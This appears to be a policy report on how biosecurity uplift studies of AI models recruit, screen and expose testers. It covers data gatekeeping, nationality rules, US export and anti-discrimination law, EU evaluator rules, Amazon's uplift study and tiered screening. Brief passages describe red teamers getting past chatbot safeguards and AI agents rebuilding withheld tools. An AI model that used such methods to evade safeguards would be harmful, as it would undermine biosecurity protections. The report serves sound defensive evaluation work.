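IBBIS is not wholly independent of the study whose data it controls, because Microsoft paid for the endowment and Alexanian is a co-author. A critic who suspects a mistake in the Microsoft study must therefore ask for the data from an organisation with ties to the people who may have made the mistake. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, and a permanent endowment gives a donor less influence than yearly grants would. Still, the study's authors should stay out of decisions on requests to check their work. The usage agreement also matters, because a critic who gets the data but may not publish what they find gains very little. Microsoft has described the agreement's non-disclosure requirements only in general terms.

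Few research groups could endow a gatekeeper for hazardous findings, as Microsoft did. A shared gatekeeper funded by governments or foundations would probably serve most groups better, including university teams. IBBIS has already discussed running similar schemes for other groups' data. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another co-author, would like someone to repeat the Microsoft study every six months, which would be impossible if each repeat took 18 months of argument over publication.

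The record of which sequences passed screening goes out of date whenever a company updates its software. The code is worth protecting only while it is hard to recreate, and the team built its procedure from open-source tools. UK AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools that developers have only partly disclosed. It expects the agents to improve at this and warns that safeguards relying on withholding a tool may then fail. Coding agents are already far better than they were when the Microsoft team chose its access tiers.

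IBBIS can declassify material once its risk has subsided, but Microsoft does not explain who decides that it has or how often the material must be reviewed. Without a review date, the easiest course for a cautious committee is to leave everything restricted, including files whose restriction no longer protects anyone.

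## Nationality requirements in US and European testing

Some test organisers have a nationality rule. OpenAI admitted only US citizens and permanent residents to its 2024 study, and a trial that Mercor advertised required proof of citizenship from one of five English-speaking countries. IBBIS and OpenAI publish no nationality rule for scientists who apply for restricted data or models. An organiser might adopt such a rule for several reasons, though some of them better support a different rule.

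### Reasons for admitting only nationals

A foreign government might use one of its citizens to find out what an unreleased model can do. It could ask a student to join a test, or threaten relatives at home until the student agreed. Citizenship has some bearing on that risk, but naturalised Americans can have relatives abroad too, and governments pay foreigners to spy for them. A citizenship requirement also would not have stopped the Ohio man who ordered plague bacteria in 1995 or Bruce Ivins, because both were Americans.

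The value of the rule depends on how much more likely foreign applicants are to be malicious. As an invented example, suppose that 3 in 10,000 applicants on temporary visas are malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 other applicants, and that a quarter of applicants hold such visas. A group of 100 testers chosen without regard to nationality would include a malicious person about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for a group of only citizens and permanent residents. If both kinds of applicant were equally likely to be malicious, the rule would achieve nothing, because the replacements would pose the same risk.

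Criminal record checks are a more practical reason for nationality requirements, because a US search finds little about someone who arrived last year. But an American who has spent ten years in Singapore has the same gap in their record, since it depends on where a person has lived. The UK AI Security Institute hires people of any nationality and asks how long they have lived in Britain, which addresses the problem more directly.

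An organiser may also worry that a foreign tester will break an NDA and go home, out of reach of a lawsuit. But 90.4% of people on temporary visas who earned US doctorates in biology in 2024 stayed in the country, according to *Don't Push STEM Talent Out* (2026), a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours more science funding.

The best argument for the rule is convenience. Checking a passport takes minutes and requires no judgement of character, and applicants know in advance whether they qualify. The rule is also easy to defend, though this protects the organiser's reputation more than it protects the public. If someone leaked a dangerous method, an organiser that had admitted foreign nationals would probably face harder questions than one that had not, even if the leaker was a citizen.

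### The deemed export rule

Organisers can also cite export law. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover knowledge as well as goods. BIS treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

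According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the release can happen in a conversation, a demonstration or a site visit. The State Department's separate rules for military technology count every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. An Iranian who became a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the Commerce rules, but both Canadian and Iranian under the State Department's.

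The Commerce rule applies to tourists, students, researchers and diplomats, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. It exempts US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. OpenAI's 2024 rule was narrower than the law's category of "US persons" because it left out refugees and people with asylum.

A foreign tester does not automatically need a licence. Another answer in BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* sets two conditions, and both must hold:

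1. The organisation intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States.
2. Sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a licence.

The Commerce Control List covers many human, animal and plant pathogens, a number of toxins, some genetic material from these organisms, and equipment such as certain fermenters, along with information required to develop or produce the listed items. It does not cover most general laboratory skills or most knowledge about how diseases spread. Information that is not on the list can still fall under the regulations, but it rarely needs a licence. The State Department separately controls technical data about biological agents modified to cause more casualties.

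The regulations also exclude a great deal of information, and two exclusions in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* matter most for AI testing. The first covers published information, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This includes library books, open web pages, talks at public conferences and manuscripts that scientists send to journals for publication. The second covers the results of "fundamental research", which is science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely and have not agreed to restrict for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS also excludes what universities teach in their listed courses.

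### A tester on a student visa

Suppose a Brazilian doctoral student in Boston applies to join a computer-based study of whether AI helps people with virology. The organiser has drawn the tasks from textbooks and journal articles. It would need to answer these questions:

1. **Is the student a foreign person?** Yes. A student visa does not bring an exemption, although a green card or asylum would.
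2. **What would the student receive?** The student would see the tasks, whatever is on the internet and the model's answers. Typing questions into a hosted model does not reveal its source code.
3. **Has someone already published the information?** The articles and textbooks remain published even when an organiser uses them in a confidential study.
4. **Does anything that remains appear on the control list?** A question writer may have added an unpublished tip for producing a listed virus, for example.
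5. **Would sending that item to Brazil require a licence?** For technology to produce listed pathogens, the answer is generally yes for every country, including Canada.

If the last answer is yes, the organiser can remove the tip, apply for a licence or keep the student away from that task. If a study uses only open literature, the analysis should nearly always end at the third question. Separately, the student's visa may limit paid work under immigration law.

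The answer depends much more on the material than on the student's home country:

| What the tester would receive | Brazilian student | French student |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks, journal articles and open web pages | No licence | No licence |
| An unpublished general laboratory technique | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Unpublished technology for making a listed fermenter | Licence | Usually no licence |
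| An unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen | Licence | Licence |

The two students' cases differ only on the fermenter, because France belongs to the Australia Group and Brazil does not. The Australia Group is a set of countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports.

The model's answers are the hardest part. If they repeat what is in the literature, they add nothing that export law controls. If the model worked out a new way to produce a listed pathogen, the tester would receive unpublished information, and the organiser could not predict this. This is a reason for caution with a strong research-only model, but there is little reason for it with a model already on public sale.

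### How secrecy weakens the exemption

Researchers can lose the fundamental research exclusion by accepting limits on what they may publish. Once an organisation decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, any technology in them becomes subject to the regulations. A broad NDA can therefore trigger the export controls that nationality rules are meant to address.

BIS allows a sponsor to check before publication that a paper does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, or to delay the paper briefly to protect patent rights. It also allows a federally funded research centre such as Los Alamos to use its own review system for its scientists and engineers. A developer's right to veto a paper for any reason goes beyond these limits. METR gave OpenAI a right of approval over its report on GPT-5, and a similar clause in a biology contract could end the exclusion for any listed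 technology in the results.

Technology from fundamental research regains its exclusion once the restrictions expire or the organiser removes them, which is another reason to put an end date in an NDA. Secrecy does not affect information that was never "technology" in the legal sense. For example, an organiser could keep its average scores secret without creating a deemed export, because scores do not help anyone produce a pathogen.

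US law does not require organisers to exclude foreign nationals from tests built on open literature, so organisers who do so are taking a precaution. Foreign nationals can also take part in tests that involve controlled technology, under a licence. Classified work normally requires a clearance, and therefore US citizenship.

According to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, most university research involves no deemed exports because the information is either uncontrolled or excluded. Upadhyay (2026), a lawyer writing for employers, warns that technology companies often overlook the deemed export rule when they hire people on student and work visas. Both can be right, since universities mostly publish their results and AI companies keep much of their technology secret. The risk also differs greatly between a company engineer with access to source code and a tester who sees only a chat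 window.

In the STREAM standard's sample answer, an imaginary company says that export controls prevented access to its test. A real company could correctly say this if its test contained unpublished production methods. Readers should expect it to confirm that the test contained listed technology, which it could do without revealing the methods.

The government can also restrict a particular model, as it did in June 2026 when it blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models. An organiser with foreign testers would have to respond quickly to such an order. Admitting only US persons does not end an organiser's duties, because BIS also regulates what US persons do anywhere in the world in connection with biological weapons.

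### The ban on citizenship discrimination

An employer that applies a nationality rule too broadly can break US anti-discrimination law. The Immigration and Nationality Act (8 U.S.C. 1324b) restricts discrimination by citizenship or national origin in hiring, firing and recruiting, but employers may limit jobs by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) says that the export regulations contain no hiring requirements and that employers should not cite them as a reason to limit jobs to citizens.

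The department wrote the guidance because some employers had misread export law. In 2023 it reached a settlement with General Motors, which had combined its export check with its check on new employees' permission to work. According to the National Law Review, the company had to separate the two checks and stop requiring permanent residents to show foreign passports. JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements* describes the department's concern with blanket policies of hiring only US persons.

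The department also sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export law to discourage refugees and people with asylum from applying. It dropped the case in 2025. The statute had not changed, so employers can't rely on the same leniency from a later administration.

The ban on citizenship discrimination covers citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on student or work visas. An AI company hiring graders could therefore probably reject the Brazilian student for not being a US person without breaking that part of the law. Using OpenAI's narrower 2024 definition for a job would be riskier. Rejecting someone because of their country of birth could be national-origin discrimination, and other federal, state and local laws may also apply.

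The statute concerns employment, so its reach depends on how the organiser engages the tester:

| Tester | Does the hiring rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Temporary employee, such as Active Site's technicians in 2026 | Yes |
| Grader whom a staffing agency recruits as an employee | Yes, and the agency must comply too |
| Independent contractor | Probably not, if the person is truly independent |
| Paid volunteer in a research study | Probably not |
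| Bounty hunter | Probably not |

To decide whether a tester is an employee or a contractor, courts look at how much control the organiser has over the work. Someone who works fixed hours on the organiser's computers, under supervision, may be an employee even if the contract says otherwise. If Mercor's two-day trial had been a job with a US employer, its five-country rule would have been hard to defend, because it would have excluded a Brazilian citizen with US permanent residence.

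OpenAI's 2024 participants gave informed consent to join a study, so the hiring rule probably did not cover them. Where the Common Rule requires participants to be selected equitably, a review board could reasonably ask which controlled information makes a nationality rule necessary.

### Non-citizens in US biology

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal statistics agency, surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate in the United States. NCSES's *Biological and biomedical sciences research doctorate recipients* gives their citizenship status for 2024:

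| Field | Doctorates | Citizens and permanent residents | Temporary visa holders | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All biological and biomedical sciences | 9,797 | 72.4% | 24.3% | 3.3% |
| Microbiology and immunology | 1,092 | 79.7% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Biochemistry, biophysics and molecular biology | 1,515 | 67.3% | 30.1% | 2.6% |
| Bioinformatics, biostatistics and computational biology | 736 | 52.0% | 45.4% | 2.6% |

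NCSES counts permanent residents with citizens, so the total share of non-citizens is higher than 24.3%. This is the right grouping for judging OpenAI's rule, which would have excluded about 2,400 new biology doctorate holders if applied to the whole class of 2024.

A nationality requirement would exclude fewer than one in five recent microbiology graduates from AI testing, but nearly half of recent computational biology graduates, who may be needed to judge AI-designed proteins or genetic sequences.

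The share is larger among postdocs, researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026) reports 69,877 postdocs in 2024, and NCSES's *Postdoc employment, by sex, citizenship status, race, and ethnicity* reports that 40,746 of them, or 58%, were on temporary visas. The share was 35.4% in 1980, according to NCSES's *Citizenship of graduate students and postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health*. These totals cover all of science, engineering and health, so the share in biology may be different.

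Postdocs would make good testers. Most have recent laboratory experience, and they are usually cheaper and easier to recruit than professors. Many earned their doctorates abroad, so the American doctorate figures don't include them.

### Conditions on evaluators in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is a tender notice for contractors to help with this work. One of its six parts covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and includes workshops on how harm might occur, private tests for the Commission's use and, on request, red teaming and uplift studies. The notice contains no nationality rule for the people who carry out the tests.

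Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that the tender's funding came from the Digital Europe Programme, whose rules concern organisations. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025–2027* (2026) opens funding to EU member states, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and other countries with an association agreement. Some AI topics carry further restrictions on organisations controlled by people or governments outside the EU, but it is unclear whether these applied to the safety tender.

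The Commission limits foreign control because it fears that another country's surveillance law could force a company to hand over sensitive European data without the knowledge of the people concerned. This risk depends on where the company is headquartered, so a French analyst at a foreign-owned firm could pose it, while a foreign analyst at a French firm might not. Every bidder must also complete a security self-assessment, and the Commission can make checks while a project is running.

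These rules did not keep American groups out. FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, announced that it would lead the chemical and biological work for three years with SecureBio and SaferAI. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American non-profits, and SaferAI is French. FAR.AI does not explain how the consortium met the eligibility rules. The subcontractors include the British research group GovAI. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, suggested that the country rules do not apply to subcontractors, but relied on an AI-generated summary of the tender.

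SecureBio now works for both governments, and describes the contract as its second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from the US centre for AI testing (SecureBio, 2026). If either side allowed only its own nationals to work on such tests, this kind of sharing would be harder, and Europe and the United States would have to find and vet separate groups of specialists.

SamuelK puts the value of the chemical and biological part at €1.8 million. One laboratory trial by Active Site cost $1.9 million, so the European budget could not pay for many large studies with human participants. The consortium will probably rely more on small groups of experts, where losing a few foreign specialists matters more than in a study of 150 novices.

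Europe has a nationality quota for its scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and national authorities and can alert the Office to serious risks. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) sought 60 experts, including specialists in biological risk, red teaming and uplift studies. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which leaves up to 12 places for others. Each of these countries should normally have between one and three members. The Commission says the limits per country are for fair geographical representation.

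All members, whatever their nationality, sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission publishes their names and CVs. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. This rule probably excludes many of the people who know most about testing, including graders and red teamers with current contracts, but it addresses a more direct conflict of interest than a nationality requirement does.

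The AI Act's code of practice covers a third group, the outside evaluators whom developers bring in to test their models. In June 2026 the AI Office was still collecting views on what qualifications and independence these evaluators should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited people with a record of high-quality evaluations and did not mention nationality. Unless the final requirements address nationality, developers will decide whether to restrict it.

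Sending test material from an American developer to an evaluator in Paris is an ordinary export, not a deemed export. The same exclusions for published information and fundamental research apply, so a test built from open literature could be sent without a licence.

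## Amazon's 527-participant study and the effect of screening on the pool of testers

A nationality rule is one of several conditions that reduce the number of people an organiser can recruit. Most organisers publish the number of participants and nothing about those who were approached but did not take part. Amazon published more in July 2026, and its figures give some idea of how many people an organiser must approach to fill a large study.

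### From 7,000 invitations to 527 participants

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study that Amazon ran with Nemesys Insights, a firm specialising in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Non-experts wrote plans for a fictional attack, some with an unreleased AI model and others with ordinary internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

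The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring range. The model met that threshold in the radiological part of the study but not in biology. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the revised version no longer met the threshold.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | Over 7,000 | 100% |
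| Registered | More than 2,000 | About 29% |
| Included in the study | 527 | About 7.5% |

The organisers found people through professors and other contacts, student and faculty mailing lists, and social media. Registrants gave their citizenship, age, military and organisational affiliations, degree, relevant courses and experience with language models. Staff then checked every registrant by hand to confirm that they were eligible and assign them to a subject.

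Gupta and colleagues do not explain what the organisers did with the citizenship and military answers. The organisers may have used them to exclude some nationalities, or only to describe the sample. The researchers also do not mention a background check, an NDA, informed consent, an ethics review or pay, though Amazon may have used all of these.

Most of the people invited never replied, so 7.5% is not a rejection rate. Some registrants had studied too much or too little biology, and others may have lost interest, been unable to attend or registered after their group was full. The researchers call the 527 "usable", so they may have discarded plans written by other people. If so, more than 527 people did the hazardous part of the work.

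The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The group sizes in the results table add up to 531, not 527, and the researchers do not explain the extra four. They report 67 expert graders but list 46 technical experts and 32 experts on how attackers operate, which makes 78. The list probably counts 11 people twice, since the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people.

The headline number also makes the biology part sound larger than it was. Only 139 people worked on biology, slightly fewer than the 153 in Active Site's laboratory trial, and they were split into three groups:

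- 45 people planned without the model on the first day, then revised their plans with it on the second.
- 45 people planned without the model and did not return.
- 49 people used the model from the start and did not return.

Having some people work both with and without the model yields more information from each recruit, because the researchers can compare each person's two results. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the model or from the four additional hours of work. Amazon partly guarded against this by requiring a gain both in this comparison and in the one between separate groups on the first day.

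### Conditions that serve the science

Some of Amazon's entry conditions were unrelated to security. A biology participant needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, and could not have completed a major or minor in biology. Courses in anatomy, nutrition and ecology did not count.

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more training because they might already be able to plan an attack, so testing them would reveal little about what the model adds. That is sensible for a study of novices. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they thought such people could not act on the model's advice and posed little additional risk. This reason is weaker, since an uplift study is meant partly to find out whether AI can help beginners. As models get better at explaining things, the minimum training requirement could exclude the people whose abilities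 change most.

Participants' skill with AI raises a similar problem. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift among people who had never used AI tools, but thought the same people might do well after six months of learning. Amazon tried to give each of its three groups a similar mix of experience, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but the result still depends on how experienced the whole sample was.

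### How many people a study needs

The number of participants matters most when success is rare. Researchers can estimate the number they need with a standard formula for comparing two success rates:

*n* = [1.645 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 1.282 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *p₁* is the success rate without AI, *p₂* is the rate with it, and *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting only differences in the AI group's favour. The 1.282 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 90%.

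Before its trial, Active Site assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. For those rates, the formula gives about 75 people per group, almost exactly the number Active Site recruited. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. Detecting a doubling of that rate, to 13.2%, would require about 349 people per group (1.52 / 0.00436).

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group | Both groups | Invitations at Amazon's rate |
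|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 | 150 | 2,000 |
| 12.0% | 27.0% | 118 | 236 | 3,100 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 349 | 698 | 9,300 |
| 6.6% | 9.9% | 1,189 | 2,378 | 31,600 |

The second row uses forecasts that Active Site collected from subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters. These respondents were closer than the planners but still expected nearly twice the success rate that the internet group achieved. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the finished trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

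The invitation figures are rough. Amazon asked for one or two days of planning, so an eight-week trial in one city would probably lose a larger share of the people invited. Adding a security condition that Amazon did not have would increase the loss further.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, reject this way of setting a study's size. After testing their protocol on volunteers, they concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. They prefer a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, and argue that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

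A small study can show where people get stuck and what they ask the model. But Amazon used its threshold to decide which parts of the model needed fixing before release, which is very close to a yes-or-no decision. A study that usually misses a doubling is a poor basis for that decision when it finds nothing. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers state what their experiment was too small to detect, which would at least stop readers from treating an inconclusive result as reassurance.

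Better measurements can make up for some of the loss in participants. Active Site divided its tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The main result did not show this pattern because it counted only people who finished all three core tasks. Amazon's experts scored each part of a plan on a scale, which also gives more information than pass or fail. By the standard used in the table, a comparison of 49 people with AI and 90 without it can detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Amazon needed a somewhat larger difference because it corrected for making many comparisons.

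### How eligibility conditions multiply

The loss of testers compounds when an organiser applies several conditions for taking part, even if each one looks mild. The example below starts with 1,000 recent doctorate holders who are willing to grade answers. The nationality figures come from the 2024 doctorate survey, and the rate for the records check is the FBI's refusal rate for select agent applicants. The last two rates are invented.

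| Condition | Share who meet it | Left from 1,000 biologists | Left from 1,000 computational biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen or permanent resident | 72% or 52% | 724 | 520 |
| Passes a records check | 99.4% | 720 | 517 |
| Will sign a broad NDA | 80% | 576 | 414 |
| Can work at a secure site on fixed dates | 50% | 288 | 207 |

An organiser who needs 25 computational biologists would have to find about 121 willing ones. The records check, which is meant to identify dangerous people, removes almost nobody. The largest losses come from where people were born and whether they can travel. An organiser who wants a larger pool would gain more by offering several sites or narrowing the NDA than by dropping the records check.

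The calculation treats the conditions as unrelated, but they probably aren't. If everyone who refused the NDA or failed another condition was also unable to travel, 500 of the biologists would remain. The records figure could instead make the estimate too high, because it comes from laboratory staff whose employers had already chosen them. A check on members of the public might turn away many more, and some people who expect to fail would never apply.

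Screening does not always shrink a field. Dias and colleagues found that select agent research attracted new scientists after 2002 despite the FBI checks, but the field also received a great deal of new money. AI testers are mostly temporary, so a tedious application is more likely to deter them than to deter someone who wants a laboratory career.

### More participants and more exposure

A larger study is more likely to give a clear answer, but it also exposes more people to the material. If one applicant in 10,000 were malicious, a rate invented for illustration, the chance of including at least one would rise from about 1.5% in a study of 150 people to about 6.8% in a study of 700. A check that stopped half of the malicious applicants would reduce the 6.8% to about 3.4%.

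How much those percentages matter depends on what the participants learned. Seven hundred people practising harmless laboratory techniques would add almost nothing to the risk, but Amazon's participants worked through an entire attack plan, and 94 of those in the biology part had help from an unreleased model.

Amazon gave participants the model under a made-up name, so they could not easily tell the public which company's product had given a particular answer. This protects the developer without requiring participants to keep a secret, but it does not protect the biological content. It may also have made it harder for participants to judge whom they were helping.

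The graders saw more of the plans than anyone else. The 139 biology participants would have produced 184 plans, counting the second-day revisions, and at least two technical experts scored each one. If the 12 biology experts shared the work equally, each scored about 31 plans. They knew which parts of those plans were sound, whereas a participant knew only one plan and had no reliable way to judge it. An organiser could also check 12 graders thoroughly without affecting the size of the experiment.

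Public records don't show whether Amazon did this. Gupta and colleagues describe the graders' qualifications, which for the experts on attackers' operations could include ten or more years in military, intelligence or police work, but they don't describe any vetting.

### Who is missing from the sample

Every study of misuse uses participants who stand in for real attackers. Paskov and colleagues write that policy decisions often depend on rare, highly capable people rather than on the average person, so the number of participants matters too. A group of 45 has about a 36% chance of including anyone from the most capable 1% of the population it samples, while a group of 350 has about a 97% chance.

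Real attackers may also have much more time. Amazon told its expert graders not to penalise short plans too heavily, because a real attacker could spend weeks or months on one. This is reasonable, but they then have to guess how a hurried student would have done with more time. Records checks and interviews could make participants even less realistic stand-ins for attackers, by removing people whose histories most resemble an attacker's. No study has compared screened and unscreened novices, so nobody knows how much difference this makes.

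Local recruitment also narrows the sample. Amazon relied partly on university mailing lists, and most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates from around Boston. Such participants probably learn new techniques and software faster than average.

In the internet group of Active Site's trial, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The pattern was similar in the AI group but not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that AI helped high scorers more than low scorers, although the trial was too small to rule this out. Selecting testers for good grades, as the 2025 advertisement for that trial did, may therefore raise success in both groups. The experiment could still measure the difference between the groups fairly, yet overstate how many members of the public could do the task.

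Experts are a narrow group as well. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people who had run or might have run uplift studies, and 16 agreed to an interview. Fourteen worked at US institutions, 13 were men, and only one worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach others. One interviewee called the field "still kind of small", and late in the search people kept recommending colleagues who were already on the list. The researchers found interviewees partly by asking earlier ones for names, which tends to make a field look more closely connected than it is. But the overlap is easy to see elsewhere too.

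Nemesys Insights is also a subcontractor in the European Union's testing consortium, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Luca Righetti of METR is a senior author of the Active Site trial and also worked on the STREAM reporting standard. Two other members of Active Site's team helped write the interview study, which RAND issued under a second title, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. This overlap spreads good methods quickly, but it also means that the people who design studies, set reporting standards and review the field may share assumptions about what an attacker would do.

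Adding recruits during a study can reveal what the first group missed. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND brought in another team, the "black cell", after noticing that some of the others were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards. The new team produced the highest-scoring plan in the study.

Statistical adjustment can only partly correct this. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested giving underrepresented participants more weight afterwards. If 5% of a sample but 50% of the target population are over 40, each older participant can count for more, though this makes the estimate less certain. Weighting cannot help if a rule excluded a group completely, because the sample contains nobody from that group.

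### How varied should red teamers be?

Two biosecurity organisations gave the US government seemingly opposite advice in 2024. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), writing for SecureBio, told NIST that red teamers should have widely different levels of skill. They argued that a beginner may not know how to ask for information a model contains, or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and that a test using only experts would miss both problems. They also wanted exercises structured enough to compare results but open enough for people to try their own ideas.

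The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), wanted only "small teams of vetted CBRN experts" to do red teaming. But its response concerned models trained on proteins or genetic sequences. Unlike chatbots, which mostly make existing knowledge easier to find and use, these models can propose designs that nobody has seen before. Three months earlier, in *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the centre had warned NIST that testers of such a model might create the hazard they were looking for.

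Both positions make sense for the systems they address. A beginner who questions a chatbot mostly receives information that experts already have, and the beginner's difficulties are part of the evidence. Beginners add little to tests of a protein-design model because they could not tell whether its output was dangerous. Even an expert might need a laboratory experiment to find out, which would carry its own risks.

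The Johns Hopkins centre therefore preferred to avoid red teaming for dangerous capabilities where it could. It suggested harmless substitutes, such as asking whether a model can improve a harmless microbe in a way that would be alarming in a dangerous one. It thought red teamers would be more useful for testing safeguards, for example by checking whether outsiders could get around access controls. Those testers would need skill in computer security, and they would see far less of the hazardous biology.

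The difference between the two kinds of AI is becoming less clear as chatbots learn to operate specialised biology software. The centre itself wanted tests of how much a chatbot helps people use such tools. A study of that question would need novices, but it might produce something new and dangerous, so neither group's advice is enough to decide who should take part.

### Splitting tasks and using harmless substitutes

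Organisers can reduce the need for screening by changing what testers see. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, recommends substitute tasks because ethical limits rule out "live-fire" trials. It also recommends checking how closely each substitute resembles the real task. A substitute that is easier than the dangerous task, or that needs different skills, can lead organisers to overestimate or underestimate harmful uplift.

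For much of its study, Amazon could have had different people write different parts of each plan, because its graders scored each part separately and had to assume that every earlier part had succeeded. Only the scores for the plan as a whole depended on one person writing all of it.

Active Site's results show a drawback of splitting work among people. In the internet group, 18% of participants assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were independent, about 2% would have managed both. Instead, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, because the same able or persistent people tended to succeed repeatedly. A study that gave each task to different people would measure only the separate rates and, by multiplying them, could underestimate the number of capable people by a factor of three.

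OpenAI's design avoids this problem because each participant attempted every stage, with a different biological agent each time. Researchers could see who did well at every stage, and the design needs no more participants than an unsplit study.

Fewer people would see hazardous questions if organisers shared them. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed that groups of organisations contribute to shared libraries of tasks, and expected large savings. Each organiser now finds its own question writers, so similar hazardous questions probably exist in several places. A shared library would need fewer writers, but a leak would spoil the tests of every organisation that relied on it.

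AI can also do some of the grading. Esvelt and colleagues suggested in early 2024 that models could grade answers and act as red teamers, and models have improved a lot since. Gupta and colleagues propose having an AI system grade plans first and experts confirm the grades. That would reduce the experts' workload, but someone would have to compare the AI's grades with human ones regularly. A model that can reliably recognise a good attack plan would also need to be kept secure.

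An interviewee suggested a study that would not require recruiting participants. Developers often release a product in stages, so researchers could compare people who get it early with people who get it late. The comparison could show how much AI speeds up ordinary laboratory work without exposing anyone to hazardous material. It would work only if the order of release were unrelated to skill, and it could not measure misuse directly.

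### Matching the screening to the exposure

Several organisations already sort sensitive things into tiers. The Frontier Model Forum does so for test results, IBBIS for data and *BioTIER* for the answers a model may give. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees likewise wanted an advisory board of outside experts to help decide how much detail each audience should see. The same reasoning could apply to testers, though no organiser in these cases has published such a scheme:

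| What the tester sees | Example | Screening that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks and a public model | Los Alamos's novices | Consent and safety training |
| Harmless tasks and a model with fewer safeguards | Active Site's AI group | The same, with supervised devices and someone reading the logs |
| Hazardous subjects in unconnected pieces | OpenAI's students | Confidentiality training and an NDA limited to the hazardous content |
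| An unrestricted model, or many graded answers | OpenAI's experts, Amazon's graders | A records check, references and a controlled workplace |
| Classified information | Some government testers | A security clearance |

Amazon's novices fall between the third and fourth rows because they wrote whole plans with an unreleased model but did not learn how good the plans were. An organiser could move them into the third row by splitting the tasks and then recruit hundreds of people without a records check.

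The main advantage of such a scheme is that strict conditions would apply to the smallest groups. The biology part of Amazon's study had 139 participants and 12 technical graders. Vetting the 12 thoroughly would cost little and would not affect the sample of novices. The weakness is that someone has to predict each group's exposure, and a model can surprise its testers. An organiser needs a rule for what happens then, such as stopping the session and moving the work to a smaller team.

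### Sharing vetted testers

Each organiser now vets its own testers or has a contractor do it. A virologist who grades answers for three developers may go through three checks and sign three NDAs. The Johns Hopkins centre's proposal for a trusted-vendor system comes closest to a shared solution, but it covers testing organisations rather than individual testers.

The centre described two versions. In the weaker one, the government would publish guidance for outside evaluators, and developers could treat evaluators that followed it as trustworthy, although no official would check that they did. In the stronger one, the government would run a system of trusted vendors, which the centre expected to encourage competition and lower prices. Small companies and university laboratories would benefit most, because they make many of the biological models and can rarely afford their own red team.

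Screening guidance that nobody checks could give a developer false confidence. Anthropic's vendors had vetted the contractors they supplied, but the company later concluded that many vendors could not have kept out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. An official or independent auditor would need to check how each vendor screens people and try to get an unsuitable applicant through.

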